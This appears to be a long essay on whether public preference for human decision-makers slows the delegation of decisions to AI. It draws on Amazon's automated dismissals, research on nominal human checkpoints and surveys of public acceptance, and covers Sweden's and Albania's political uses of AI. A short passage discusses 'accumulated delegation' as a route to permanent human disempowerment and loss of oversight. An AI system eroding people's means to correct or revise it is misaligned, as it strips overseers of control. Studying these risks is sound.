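# Public demand for human decision-makers as a brake on delegating decisions to AI

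## What the claim is, and what counts as a real human checkpoint

Employers, banks, hospitals, courts and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or recommend decisions about people. Many people want a human to make the important decisions, even where a machine could do the job. That preference might act as a brake, keeping people in charge of those decisions as AI systems grow more capable. It might also lead to people only signing off on decisions that machines have already made. A dispute over an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore centered on whether people were making the decisions or only signing off on them.

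In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints of unfair labour practices, about a worker the company had dismissed. The lawyer said Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one site in about a year for missing productivity quotas. Its system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Lecher (2019) reported the letter in The Verge, in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, along with Amazon's reply that supervisors could override the process. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* puts the number fired at about 300 full-time workers, roughly a tenth of the warehouse's workforce.

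Amazon's outside lawyer had written that after several warnings the system ended a worker's employment by itself. An Amazon spokesperson then called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminated employees, and the company told reporters that the lawyer had got the facts wrong. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, managers went out daily to ask workers about unexplained absences from their stations, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them.

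Both accounts may be partly true. Supervisors may have been able to stop a dismissal but hardly ever did so, or they may have been able to stop a warning but not the dismissal that followed repeated warnings. Amazon's public statements do not make clear which was the case.

### Demand, acceptance and delegation

Marc Perrone, president of a large food and retail workers' union, told CBS News it was "surreal" that a company could fire its own workers without any human involvement. That is a *legitimacy demand*, the wish that a human make a decision as a condition of accepting it as rightful. *Perceived legitimacy* is how far people accept a decision, or whoever makes it, as rightful, and researchers measure it through surveys and behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an experiment on public reactions to AI in the state, treats trust and a sense of control as two foundations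 of perceived legitimacy. Demand and acceptance can differ, since a person may tell a pollster that only a human should judge and then live with a machine's ruling without complaint.

*Delegation* means handing a decision to an AI system, whether in law or only in practice. If the lawyer's letter was right, Amazon had delegated dismissals to its tracking software, regardless of its managers' job descriptions.

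A *human checkpoint* is a point in a process where an AI's output can't take effect until a person acts. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles that people often confuse. With a *human in the loop*, the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. With a *human on the loop*, the process runs by default, and the person can stop or change it. The boundary is between a computer that acts once somebody approves and one that gives somebody a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux still count a mandatory sign-off as a human in the loop, however routine it has become.

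By this test, the Baltimore supervisor was on the loop. The system sent a warning unless somebody stopped it, so a supervisor who was too busy to look produced the same result as one who had looked and agreed. Strictly speaking, Amazon's override was not a checkpoint. Requiring a signature before each warning went out would have made it one, but would have guaranteed very little, because people can sign without looking.

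### Information, competence, time and authority

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected the idea that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop amounts to meaningful involvement. It held that the reviewer has to be informed and independent enough to reach a separate judgement. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds from an engineer's perspective that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that judgement in the time available.

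In a *meaningful checkpoint*, then, a human has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and sometimes does. A *nominal checkpoint* exists on paper, but the human in it almost never affects the outcome. Other writers list similar requirements. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) starts from a test by European data protection authorities, who wanted a reviewer with all the relevant data and the "authority and competence to change the decision", and adds time, support and a fair share of liability. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) require causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and "fitting intentions". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise includes willingness to intervene. Motive is a useful addition because a reviewer who meets the other four conditions may still prefer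 not to make trouble.

Documents from a different Amazon warehouse, JFK8 on Staten Island, show the work in more detail and help assess how the Baltimore supervisor would score, though procedures at the two sites may have differed. Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines*, which managers at JFK8 followed in 2019, cover "time off task", the minutes during which a worker's scanner sits idle. On every shift, each manager had to find the person with the most idle time, ask for an explanation, and subtract any minutes for which there had been a "true barrier". Two hours in a day meant dismissal. Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) describes a worker whose scanner had logged 3 hours and 57 minutes of inactivity. The worker could justify 1 hour and 12 minutes, some of it lost to a workstation fault, and was dismissed for the remaining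 2 hours and 45 minutes.

As for information, the scanner log recorded exact times but not reasons. Amazon's *Update on our vision to be Earth's best employer* acknowledged that people log off for many legitimate reasons, such as a mechanical failure or a conversation with their manager. Unless a supervisor went and asked, they would have nothing to weigh against the recorded times.

Competence was probably the easiest condition to meet, because someone who runs a warehouse floor knows which stations keep breaking down. It is harder to judge whether the managers had enough time. Staten Island managers had until the end of the worker's next scheduled shift, far longer than people have in some of the cases Wagner collects. A European border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. A driver needs about 10 seconds to take back basic control of a self-driving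 car, and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately.

The main doubt is whether Staten Island managers had enough authority. They could subtract minutes, and did in the case above, so they had some influence. They also had to clear each write-up with human resources, so the process required action from two people. But the guidelines let managers deduct time only for a barrier, not out of mercy or because they thought two hours was the wrong limit. Targets can limit a manager's authority further. According to PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*, workers in the bottom 5 per cent at Canadian warehouses were eligible for written warnings. A manager can excuse one of those workers, but there will always be a bottom 5 per cent. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, and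 an override that cannot change the rule comes close to being one.

Counting can show whether the reviewer "sometimes does" change the outcome. The *override rate* is the share of a machine's recommendations that the human rejects or changes, and Amazon's replies to CBS News and KUOW did not include this figure for Baltimore. Wagner takes very rare disagreement as a sign that the human lacks real agency. That seems a reasonable warning, but it isn't enough to settle the matter. If a machine errs in two cases out of a hundred, an ideal reviewer overrides it twice, and the other 98 agreements are not evidence of idleness. Baum and Laux make the related point that someone who watches a process closely and deliberately leaves it alone would have vetoed a defective output, even if none appeared. A low override rate can therefore reveal that a checkpoint is nominal only if someone has an independent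 estimate of how often the machine is wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) finds a similar problem in the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be *able* to override high-risk systems, an ability that regulators and clients struggle to verify.

### Rubber stamps, scapegoats and advertising

Wagner calls the nominal checkpoint *quasi-automation*, in which people serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system". One example is a police officer who searches air passengers because an algorithm has flagged them. The officer may in theory ignore the flag, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely in practice, partly because police forces use the searches to find out whether the algorithm works. The officer is still personally accountable for each search. Organisations have a legal motive for such arrangements, since rules that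 restrict purely automated decisions may no longer apply once a human takes part.

When a decision of this kind goes wrong, the human who took part is the obvious person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were feeding water to the cooling system. They had no direct indicator of a critical water level and were misled by the tank from which they inferred it. Early news coverage blamed human error. Elish holds the operators partly responsible, since their actions made the accident worse, but objects to accounts that leave out the control room's designers and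 the plant's managers. A Baltimore supervisor who failed to stop an unjust dismissal would be easy to blame in the same way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also warns against placing experts in chains of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, merely to absorb liability.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term, modelled on "greenwashing", for language organisations use in public to present an AI system in the best light by mentioning a human without disclosing what the human does. They dislike the loop metaphor altogether. In a robot, signals run from sensors to a controller and instructions run back, so a person can be part of the circuit. A system that sorts job applicants usually has no such return path, and the phrase "human in the loop" leaves open who sees what, when they can step in, and whether doing so has any effect. Wilson and colleagues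 suspect humanwashing when the human has no evident effect on the decision.

These failures often occur together, but not always. A firm can run a quasi-automated process without advertising its human reviewers, and a conscientious reviewer with plenty of time can still be blamed for flaws in a system someone else designed.

### Five conditions for a brake

Public demand can slow delegation in a way that preserves control over AI only if five conditions hold. People must want a human who does more than sign off on decisions. Their demand must become a binding rule. The reviewer required by that rule must be able to change outcomes. Competition must not erode the reviewer's role. Finally, the rule must cover the decisions that matter for control.

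Since all five must hold, the chance of an effective brake is the product of their chances, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

P(brake) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If, for illustration, each of them stood at 80 per cent, the product would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Strong poll numbers are therefore a poor guide to the result, because they bear mainly on p₁. If a late step fails, the earlier ones can still achieve something worthwhile, such as fairer dismissals or a few years' delay.

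Optimists about public opinion think people want a decision-maker who will listen and can be persuaded, so they will eventually get angry if a human merely signs off on decisions. Sceptics expect people to accept a human's name on the decision as enough, or to stop asking for a human at all. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox" in which an AI's decisions seem more objective than an official's, and therefore more legitimate, exactly where humans are least able to check them.

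Public opinion isn't binding until someone writes it into a *human-in-the-loop mandate*, which is a law, regulation or contract that requires a human to operate, review or decide. The hope is that unions, professions and legislators will do this, much as California did for dismissals with SB 947 in 2026. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) compares that law with Amazon's old override. But lawmakers may instead write rules that a person can satisfy just by signing. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the European right of that name has failed to achieve any of its purposes, from accuracy to dignity.

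When a rule requires a human reviewer and an employer has appointed one, optimists believe that a reviewer with information, competence, time and authority will catch errors the machine misses. Sceptics expect even well-equipped reviewers to gradually come to agree with the machine because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence.

Reviewers also cost money and slow decisions down. Optimists answer that a mandate binding every competitor might remove the advantage of doing without them. Sceptics expect firms to cut the time reviewers spend on each case, and rivals outside the mandate to drop reviewers entirely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will come to see AI as a faster and perhaps cheaper replacement for human operators. As a remedy, it suggests that each nation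 insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons.

The fifth condition depends on what "control" means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses "accumulated delegation" as one possible route to permanent human disempowerment. Its test is whether people can still use their institutions to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The existential danger, on this view, is permanently losing the means of revision, rather than AI taking over tasks that people used to do. A supervisor who reviews warehouse dismissals may therefore help the workers a great deal while adding almost nothing to human control of AI. Optimists hope that laws and habits formed around dismissals and diagnoses will spread to armies, ministries and AI laboratories. Sceptics answer that people demand a human where they can see a decision being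 made, and that the decisions that most affect control are made largely out of sight.

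## How much people want a human to decide, and what they accept instead

A growing minority of people want humans to make decisions without help from AI. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 adults in Switzerland in early 2022 and a similar number in summer 2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They distinguished four arrangements: a human deciding alone, a human deciding with AI assistance, an AI whose decisions a human could change, and an AI deciding alone. Support for a human deciding alone rose from 18 to 26 per cent, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent.

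The timing doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, since much else happened in those 17 months. But the result counts against the idea that people steadily come to accept AI as they see more of it. It also shows that most respondents didn't reject AI outright, since even in 2023 about three-quarters did not insist on a human working alone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, similarly found that people tend to support AI where it assists humans and to be more sceptical where it replaces human judgement or threatens their rights.

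Most people, then, want a human to take part in a decision if it is to be legitimate. Surveys of this kind can't show how much they would give up for this, or how much the human would have to do.

### Human involvement in hiring, policing and budgets

Making people choose between a human decision-maker and something else they want can show how much they want the human. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, surveyed 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Each saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and picked the system in each pair they would rather face. The systems differed in who made the decision and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent). Some also offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent audit for bias.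 In this *conjoint experiment*, the researchers set every feature at random so they could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that an applicant chooses it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
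| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Having a human decide influenced people's choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. That is a large effect, especially since the participants could imagine facing such a decision themselves. Wang and colleagues caution that the figures are not exchange rates, so they do not show that applicants would accept exactly 20 more errors per hundred to have a human decide.

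People also prefer human involvement in government decisions, though by a smaller margin. For *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (2023), Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The participants read about three decisions: where police should expect violent crime, which pupils a school should admit, and where a government should settle refugees so that they find work. The researchers divided the participants into four groups, each of which read about a different procedure.

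In one version, a human analysed the case and decided. In another, an algorithm did both, and nobody could override it. In the other two, a human made the final decision with an algorithm's help. In one of these, the human also analysed every case, while in the other they usually relied on the algorithm and analysed only some cases themselves.

On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), participants gave 5.20 to a human who always did their own analysis alongside the algorithm, 4.89 to a human without an algorithm, 4.84 to a human who usually followed the algorithm, and 4.64 to the algorithm alone. The highest and lowest scores are clearly separated from the middle two, but the gaps are small. Participants preferred human involvement but tolerated its absence, rating even the algorithm alone above the midpoint.

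A German experiment distinguished between several kinds of legitimacy. Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, asked 572 members of a volunteer panel in 2019 about the European Union's annual budget. Everyone saw the same budget, but some read that EU politicians had drawn it up, some that an AI system had decided it alone, and some that politicians had passed a budget suggested by AI.

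Respondents rated politicians who used AI suggestions as highly as politicians alone on the fairness of the process, the likely results and acceptance of the decision. They rated AI alone lower on all three. Politicians who used AI suggestions scored lower than politicians alone only on whether citizens could influence the decision. Politicians alone averaged just 1.9 out of 5 on that measure, and the score was 0.26 points lower when they used AI suggestions and 0.49 points lower when AI decided alone. Respondents seem to have thought that citizens have little influence when politicians decide, and would have even less with AI involved.

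The panel's members were well educated and unpaid, and most probably had some interest in the topic. They also answered before chatbots made AI familiar. The result is still useful because it shows how much public acceptance a government might lose by using an AI's suggestions. If politicians stayed formally in charge, the only loss was in people's sense of having a say.

### When people choose the machine

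In other experiments, people readily gave up their preference for a human. Bambauer and Risch's *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reported on 3,971 usable responses from Americans on Mechanical Turk. Each respondent imagined one of four decisions: who would win a coffee-shop gift card, whether they would get a bank loan, whether they could join a promising clinical trial, or whether they had to pay a traffic fine. Respondents were first assigned a human or an algorithm to make the decision, then read about the price, speed and error rate of both and could switch.

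When price and speed were equal and both error rates were unknown, 65 per cent chose the human, but the same share chose the algorithm when it was faster or cheaper. In the traffic case, "cheaper" meant that a driver who lost would pay a fine of $200 if the algorithm decided, compared with $300 if the judge did.

A better price even led some people to choose a worse decision-maker. When the human rarely made mistakes and the algorithm often did, 17 per cent chose the algorithm at equal prices and 34 per cent chose it when it offered a better deal. Bambauer and Risch left out the most serious decisions, such as criminal sentencing, but their results give some reason to expect a stronger preference for humans there. The share choosing a human was higher for the traffic fine, at 56 per cent, than for the gift card, at about 44 per cent.

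People also tended to stay with the decision-maker they started with. According to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a summary by the same two authors, 62 per cent of those who started with an algorithm kept it, and 58 per cent of those who started with a human kept the human. An organisation that makes AI the default and offers a human on request could therefore expect many people not to ask for one. A clear difference in accuracy could overcome this tendency. Among people who started with an error-prone human and could switch to an algorithm that rarely made mistakes, 72 per cent switched.

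These fines and loans were imaginary, but Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, used real money. Their 212 participants, nearly all students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. The experimenters then paired the participants and let them ask for either a human with no stake in the outcome or an algorithm to decide whether to redistribute the pair's earnings. Participants chose the algorithm almost 64 per cent of the time.

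Chugunova and Luhan found no evidence for their suspicion that people would choose an algorithm to avoid a biased human. They asked all participants at the start which of two paintings they preferred, a trivial choice that can still make people favour those who share their taste. Some participants later learned whether the human decider had picked the same painting as they or their partner had. The algorithm was about equally popular whether participants could expect the human to favour them, favour their partner or treat both alike.

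Participants may instead have chosen the algorithm because they trusted a crowd over one stranger, rather than a machine over a human. The algorithm drew on a survey of 506 people's views about fair distributions, and participants knew that it used the views of several hundred people. Their attitudes to risk did not explain the choice, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the experiment could not fully exclude it.

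Participants were nonetheless slightly more satisfied with the decisions humans made, whatever the outcome. The algorithm was less consistent than the humans. It drew its answer separately for each kind of token, and 13 per cent of its decisions followed no recognisable principle of fairness, compared with 3 per cent of the humans' decisions. Participants strongly disliked such decisions, but their small preference for human decisions remained after Chugunova and Luhan accounted for this.

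People's experience of human officials may matter too. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021) in which black participants preferred an automated red-light camera to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force employed too few black officers. People who expect unfair treatment from a person may see a requirement for human judgement as a threat. The kind of decision also matters. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a study of four decisions, found that human and automated deciders differed in how acceptable people found them for jobs, mortgages and prison, but not clearly for insurance.

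### Whether a nominal human is enough

If people were content with a human who merely signed off on decisions, organisations could easily satisfy them. The most direct evidence on this is the fairness scores from Hermstrüwer and Langenbach. Participants rated the human who usually followed the algorithm about as fair as a human who did all the work, and the difference between 4.84 and 4.89 was not statistically significant. This result alone does not show that people consider a token human as good as one who actually decides.

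That conclusion goes too far, because the best-rated procedure was a human who used the algorithm and always checked it. This scored 0.56 points higher than an algorithm alone, while a human who usually deferred to the algorithm scored only 0.20 points higher. Participants noticed and rewarded the extra work. Even the deferring human's role was more than nominal, since they had the final say and sometimes analysed a case themselves. Nobody tested a human who never analysed cases.

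The hiring experiment is more concerning. In one arrangement, the AI screened applicants and a human then decided among those who passed, so the human never saw anyone the AI had rejected. This arrangement still gained 25.7 points over AI alone, nearly as much as the 28.7 points for a human who decided after an AI's suggestions. Respondents saw it described only as "AI screens applicants first, human decides", and many may not have realized that the human wouldn't see every applicant. Real applicants are unlikely to read a careers page more closely, so an employer could probably win most of the goodwill that a human brings without having anyone read the applications its AI rejects.

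Older research supports this. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that letting people have their say makes a procedure seem fairer, even when they speak too late to affect the decision. They also cite an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much. People evidently value control partly for the feeling of having it.

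Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested how that feeling affects the quality of decisions. In their experiment, which they summarise in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, predicted how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could get help from a statistical model or from human estimates. The two sources gave almost identical recommendations, and the students knew that both were equally accurate on average.

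When the students had to accept the recommendation unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, though the loss was not statistically significant for predictions that started from the algorithm's recommendation. The students were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct large errors, they made smaller adjustments.

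The students were making decisions about other people, so the experiment is evidence about those who use AI rather than those subject to its decisions. It matters because organisations need their staff to accept a new system. A human checkpoint can make staff more willing to accept it, and so speed up delegation rather than slow it.

People seem to prefer meaningful human review to nominal review if somebody explains the difference. Experimenters explain it in a sentence or two, but organisations have little reason to. A rejected applicant who is told that "a human made the final decision" can't easily find out how long that person spent on it. People outside the experiments are therefore probably worse than participants at telling meaningful review from nominal review.

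### Objections of principle and objections about performance

Some people object to AI decision-makers because they think AI makes too many mistakes, and others because they think a machine shouldn't make the decision, however good it is. Better AI should weaken objections about performance but not objections of principle, so how long public demand for human decision-makers lasts depends partly on which kind is more common.

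Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults in 2025. Participants rated occupations from a list of 940, once for AI as it was then and again for an imagined AI that did the job better than humans and at lower cost. They supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations in the first case and 58 per cent in the second. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes the result as good news for businesses, because most public hesitation should fade as AI improves.

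Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. It was strongest for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, and for these a better and cheaper AI did not change people's minds. They collected 23,570 occupation ratings, according to the abstract quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). That is no more than about 25 people per occupation on average, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single job.

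The protected jobs mostly involve care, emotional support or spiritual leadership. People who want a human priest probably care more about a relationship with another person than about keeping AI under control. If these are the jobs that stay human, public demand will protect something people value without doing much to slow delegation in government ministries or companies. One protected job, fraud examiner, is closer to the decisions this debate is about. Friis and Riley place it, along with school psychologist, among the occupations where AI is capable but people find its use repugnant.

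The hiring experiment seems to contradict the finding that performance matters most. Wang and colleagues reasoned that, if applicants want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the system wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants than when it rejects 10 per cent. But any change in the value of an appeal across that range was smaller than 3 percentage points in either direction. The value of having a human from the start was just as stable, and the value of a bias audit changed by less than 5 points.

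The researchers could not show that the value of having a human decide stayed this steady, but they also found no support for the error-correction explanation. Applicants apparently care about how an employer treats them as well as about the chance of a mistake. This evidence has two limits. The experiment did not include a near-perfect system, since even the best one rejected one qualified applicant in ten. The researchers also did not tell applicants how well an appeal worked, so some may have assumed that it would be little use against a bad system.

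Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found signs that people's preferences depend on both accuracy and other concerns. Participants thought an algorithm alone was about as accurate as a human alone but rated it less fair, and controlling for perceived accuracy hardly changed this gap. They preferred a human with an algorithm to a human alone, partly because they expected the combination to be more accurate. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, 60 per cent still chose a human when both options had low error rates and everything else was equal.

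These findings fit together if a principled preference can still be outweighed. Job seekers may value a human decision for its own sake, whatever the error rate, and still choose an AI that offers enough in return. When Friis and Riley offered people an AI that was both better and cheaper, support for automation nearly doubled. That could happen even if people still wanted a human to decide, as long as they wanted the benefits more.

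The first condition for a brake is that people want a human who does more than sign off, and this demand is therefore weaker than it appears in the strongest poll results. As AI gets more accurate and cheaper, people will give up more by insisting on a human, and only demand based on principle will hold. That demand looks real but modest in most occupations.

### Trust that rises before it falls

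People who read about a better AI in a survey don't have to live with it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* examines what might happen after people accept such a system. In it, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr analysed responses from 1,198 people in the UK, each of whom read about tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessment for bail. In some versions, human officials did the work as they do now, while in others participants read that AI did it and what the advantages were.

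Reading about those benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also increased, by 0.36 points, the feeling that people were losing control over important decisions. Both effects appeared in all three areas. A government that measured only trust would miss the increased sense of lost control.

Other participants read about the same benefits and then about one of three problems. These were *dependency*, meaning that the state loses the human expertise it would need to go back to human decisions, that AI decisions may be hard to challenge, and that outsiders may be unable to see how the AI reaches them. Reading about any of these problems pushed trust below the level for human officials and sharply increased the sense of lost control. With human officials, 45 per cent of participants felt a lack of control, compared with 82 per cent of those who read about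 dependency. Between 66 and 71 per cent of the participants who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and his co-authors call the process they fear "failure by success". Early gains in efficiency make people trust the government more, so the government uses AI more widely. People then become aware of the problems this brings, and their trust and sense of control fall.

The experiment shows how people react when they read about these problems, but not whether they will notice them unprompted or whether that will take months or years. The comparison was also uneven, because no group read a similar paragraph about the faults of human officials, who can be hard to challenge and understand too. Some of the drop in trust may be a reaction to having just read bad news.

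If the sequence does occur, public demand for human decision-makers would peak too late to be an effective brake. It would be weakest while a government was deciding whether to keep trained staff, and strongest after they had gone. A law passed then could require a human to sign decisions, but it could not quickly replace the people who knew how to make them. Demand would be more useful before the benefits had won people over, but the evidence suggests that is when people are most easily satisfied.

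### What people do when the choice is theirs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from asking people questions. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, almost 60 per cent relied on surveys, and another 12 per cent used experiments within surveys. People responding to a vignette, a short description of an imaginary case, face no real consequences, such as losing a job or waiting six months for a human to become available. They think about the decision-maker because the researcher has asked them to. Outside the experiment, they may never learn that an AI was involved, or may care only about the result. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes a related distinction between trusting an AI system and relying on it.

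Bambauer and Risch accidentally observed how people respond to a real automated decision. They used software to reject, without pay, survey workers who had failed an attention-check question. More than twenty of the rejected workers wrote to ask that a human, one of the researchers, override the software's decision, though only 50 cents was at stake. These workers earned money online and might have been unusually comfortable with algorithms, and just over half of the survey's respondents had chosen an algorithm.

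The twenty-odd complaints among some 300 rejected workers suggest that the demand for a human is different before and after a decision, though they can't establish how people in general behave. People choosing a decision-maker in advance can compare prices and error rates, but once a decision has gone against them, they want a person who will listen and might change it. Most experiments study people choosing in advance, while campaigns for human review usually draw on the anger of people who have already lost.

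Widespread use of personal agents, AI programs that buy things and send email for their users, would show that people like delegating their own chores. It would be weak evidence that they accept an employer or a government delegating decisions about them. Users choose their agent, can limit what it spends, and can stop using it if it does badly. A benefit claimant or job applicant didn't choose the system that judges them and can't dismiss it. People who use an agent may well also tell a pollster that AI is advancing too fast, without necessarily being hypocritical.

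Using AI agents could change people's attitudes over time. People who get used to an agent that handles their bills competently may see less reason to object when a bank uses one to handle their loan. They may also learn first-hand how such systems fail. The second of the two Swiss surveys found less acceptance, after AI had become much more visible, but both took place before such agents were common, so they are a poor guide to which effect will be stronger.

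People who object to an organisation's use of AI may have to give up something they need in order to avoid it. About two-thirds of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Wang and colleagues, who cite that figure, also report that the share of US organisations using AI for human resources tasks rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025. Someone who needs work can't rule out so many employers and will apply anyway, so an employer can't tell from the number of applications whether people accept the system or had nowhere else to go.

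## How the public reacts when political leaders consult or appoint AI

Voters can reject a politician more easily than job seekers can reject an employer, so politics should show more clearly whether people act on their preference for human decision-makers. In recent years, one prime minister has admitted to consulting a chatbot, another has appointed an AI "minister", and a few candidates have promised that an AI would govern.

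People who object when political leaders consult or appoint AI may accept leaders taking its advice but insist that a human hold the power. Public pressure would then keep a person in charge, though perhaps only in name. Alternatively, people may be criticising leaders who admit to using AI while failing to notice those who keep quiet. In that case, the pressure would mostly encourage leaders not to disclose their use of AI.

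### A Swedish prime minister's second opinion

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, told an interviewer that he used ChatGPT "quite often", if only for a second opinion. Gizmodo's *Prime Minister of Sweden Dragged for Admitting He Uses ChatGPT* quotes the kinds of questions he meant, such as what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite.

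Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, thought that the more Kristersson relied on AI for simple things, the more likely he was to become overconfident in it, and she wanted a guarantee that it was reliable. She also objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT". Signe Krantz complained in the newspaper Aftonbladet that chatbots mostly guess and tell users what they want to hear.

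A better chatbot might satisfy Krantz, but Dignum's point about votes would apply even to a flawless one. It would also apply to a prime minister's human policy advisers, who aren't elected either. The difference is that journalists and members of parliament can often find out who a human adviser is and ask what they recommended.

Kristersson's spokesperson defended his use of chatbots by saying that it involved no sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. That addressed the worry about security but not the objection about authority. People outside the prime minister's office could not tell how much he relied on the answers, and Gizmodo wondered whether he had only been trying to seem hip. His critics were responding to a remark in an interview, not to a decision that a chatbot was known to have changed.

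Any political damage is too small or too well hidden to measure. Kristersson's coalition lost its majority in the election of 13 September 2026, and ABC News' *Sweden PM Kristersson to resign after opposition wins narrow majority in election* (2026) reported that he planned to resign. The left-leaning bloc won 176 seats to the right's 173. The right would have won if two seats had gone the other way, so even a slight embarrassment could in principle have affected the result.

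But the campaign was about other things. Cole (2026), in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*, describes the vote as a referendum on whether the far right should be part of a government. The opposition leader, Magdalena Andersson, campaigned on migration, climate, care for the elderly, health, growth and jobs. She then failed to form a government, and on 30 November parliament confirmed Kristersson for a second term. Admitting that he used a chatbot did not end his career, but the election came thirteen months after the interview, and without a poll that asked voters about the remark, nobody can separate its effect from that of other events.

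### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, went much further. In September 2025 he announced a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar depicted as a woman in traditional dress, whose name means "sun". According to Courthouse News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025), Diella started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services platform, and Microsoft helped with the project.

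Diella's stated task was to oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports Rama's promise that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Rama was arguing that people could trust the decisions because no human made them. That could appeal to people who expect officials to treat them unfairly, much as some black Americans preferred a traffic camera to a police officer.

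The weakness in this argument is that people still build, buy and instruct the machine. An analysis in European Western Balkans (2025) argued that the promise was hard to believe because Albania had come to resemble a single-party state, in which the ruling party had captured nearly all the institutions and constantly attacked the media. It described the AI minister as an extension of Rama's leadership style, which it called authoritarian.

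A week after the appointment, parliament watched a video of the avatar giving a speech. The speech included the assurance that Diella was "not here to replace people, but to help them", as Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament* reports, and a reply to critics who had called Diella unconstitutional because it was not human. Diella had no speaking rights of its own. Koha's *Diella" speaks in the Assembly* explains that Rama gave it some of the prime minister's speaking time, arguing that the president's decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities.

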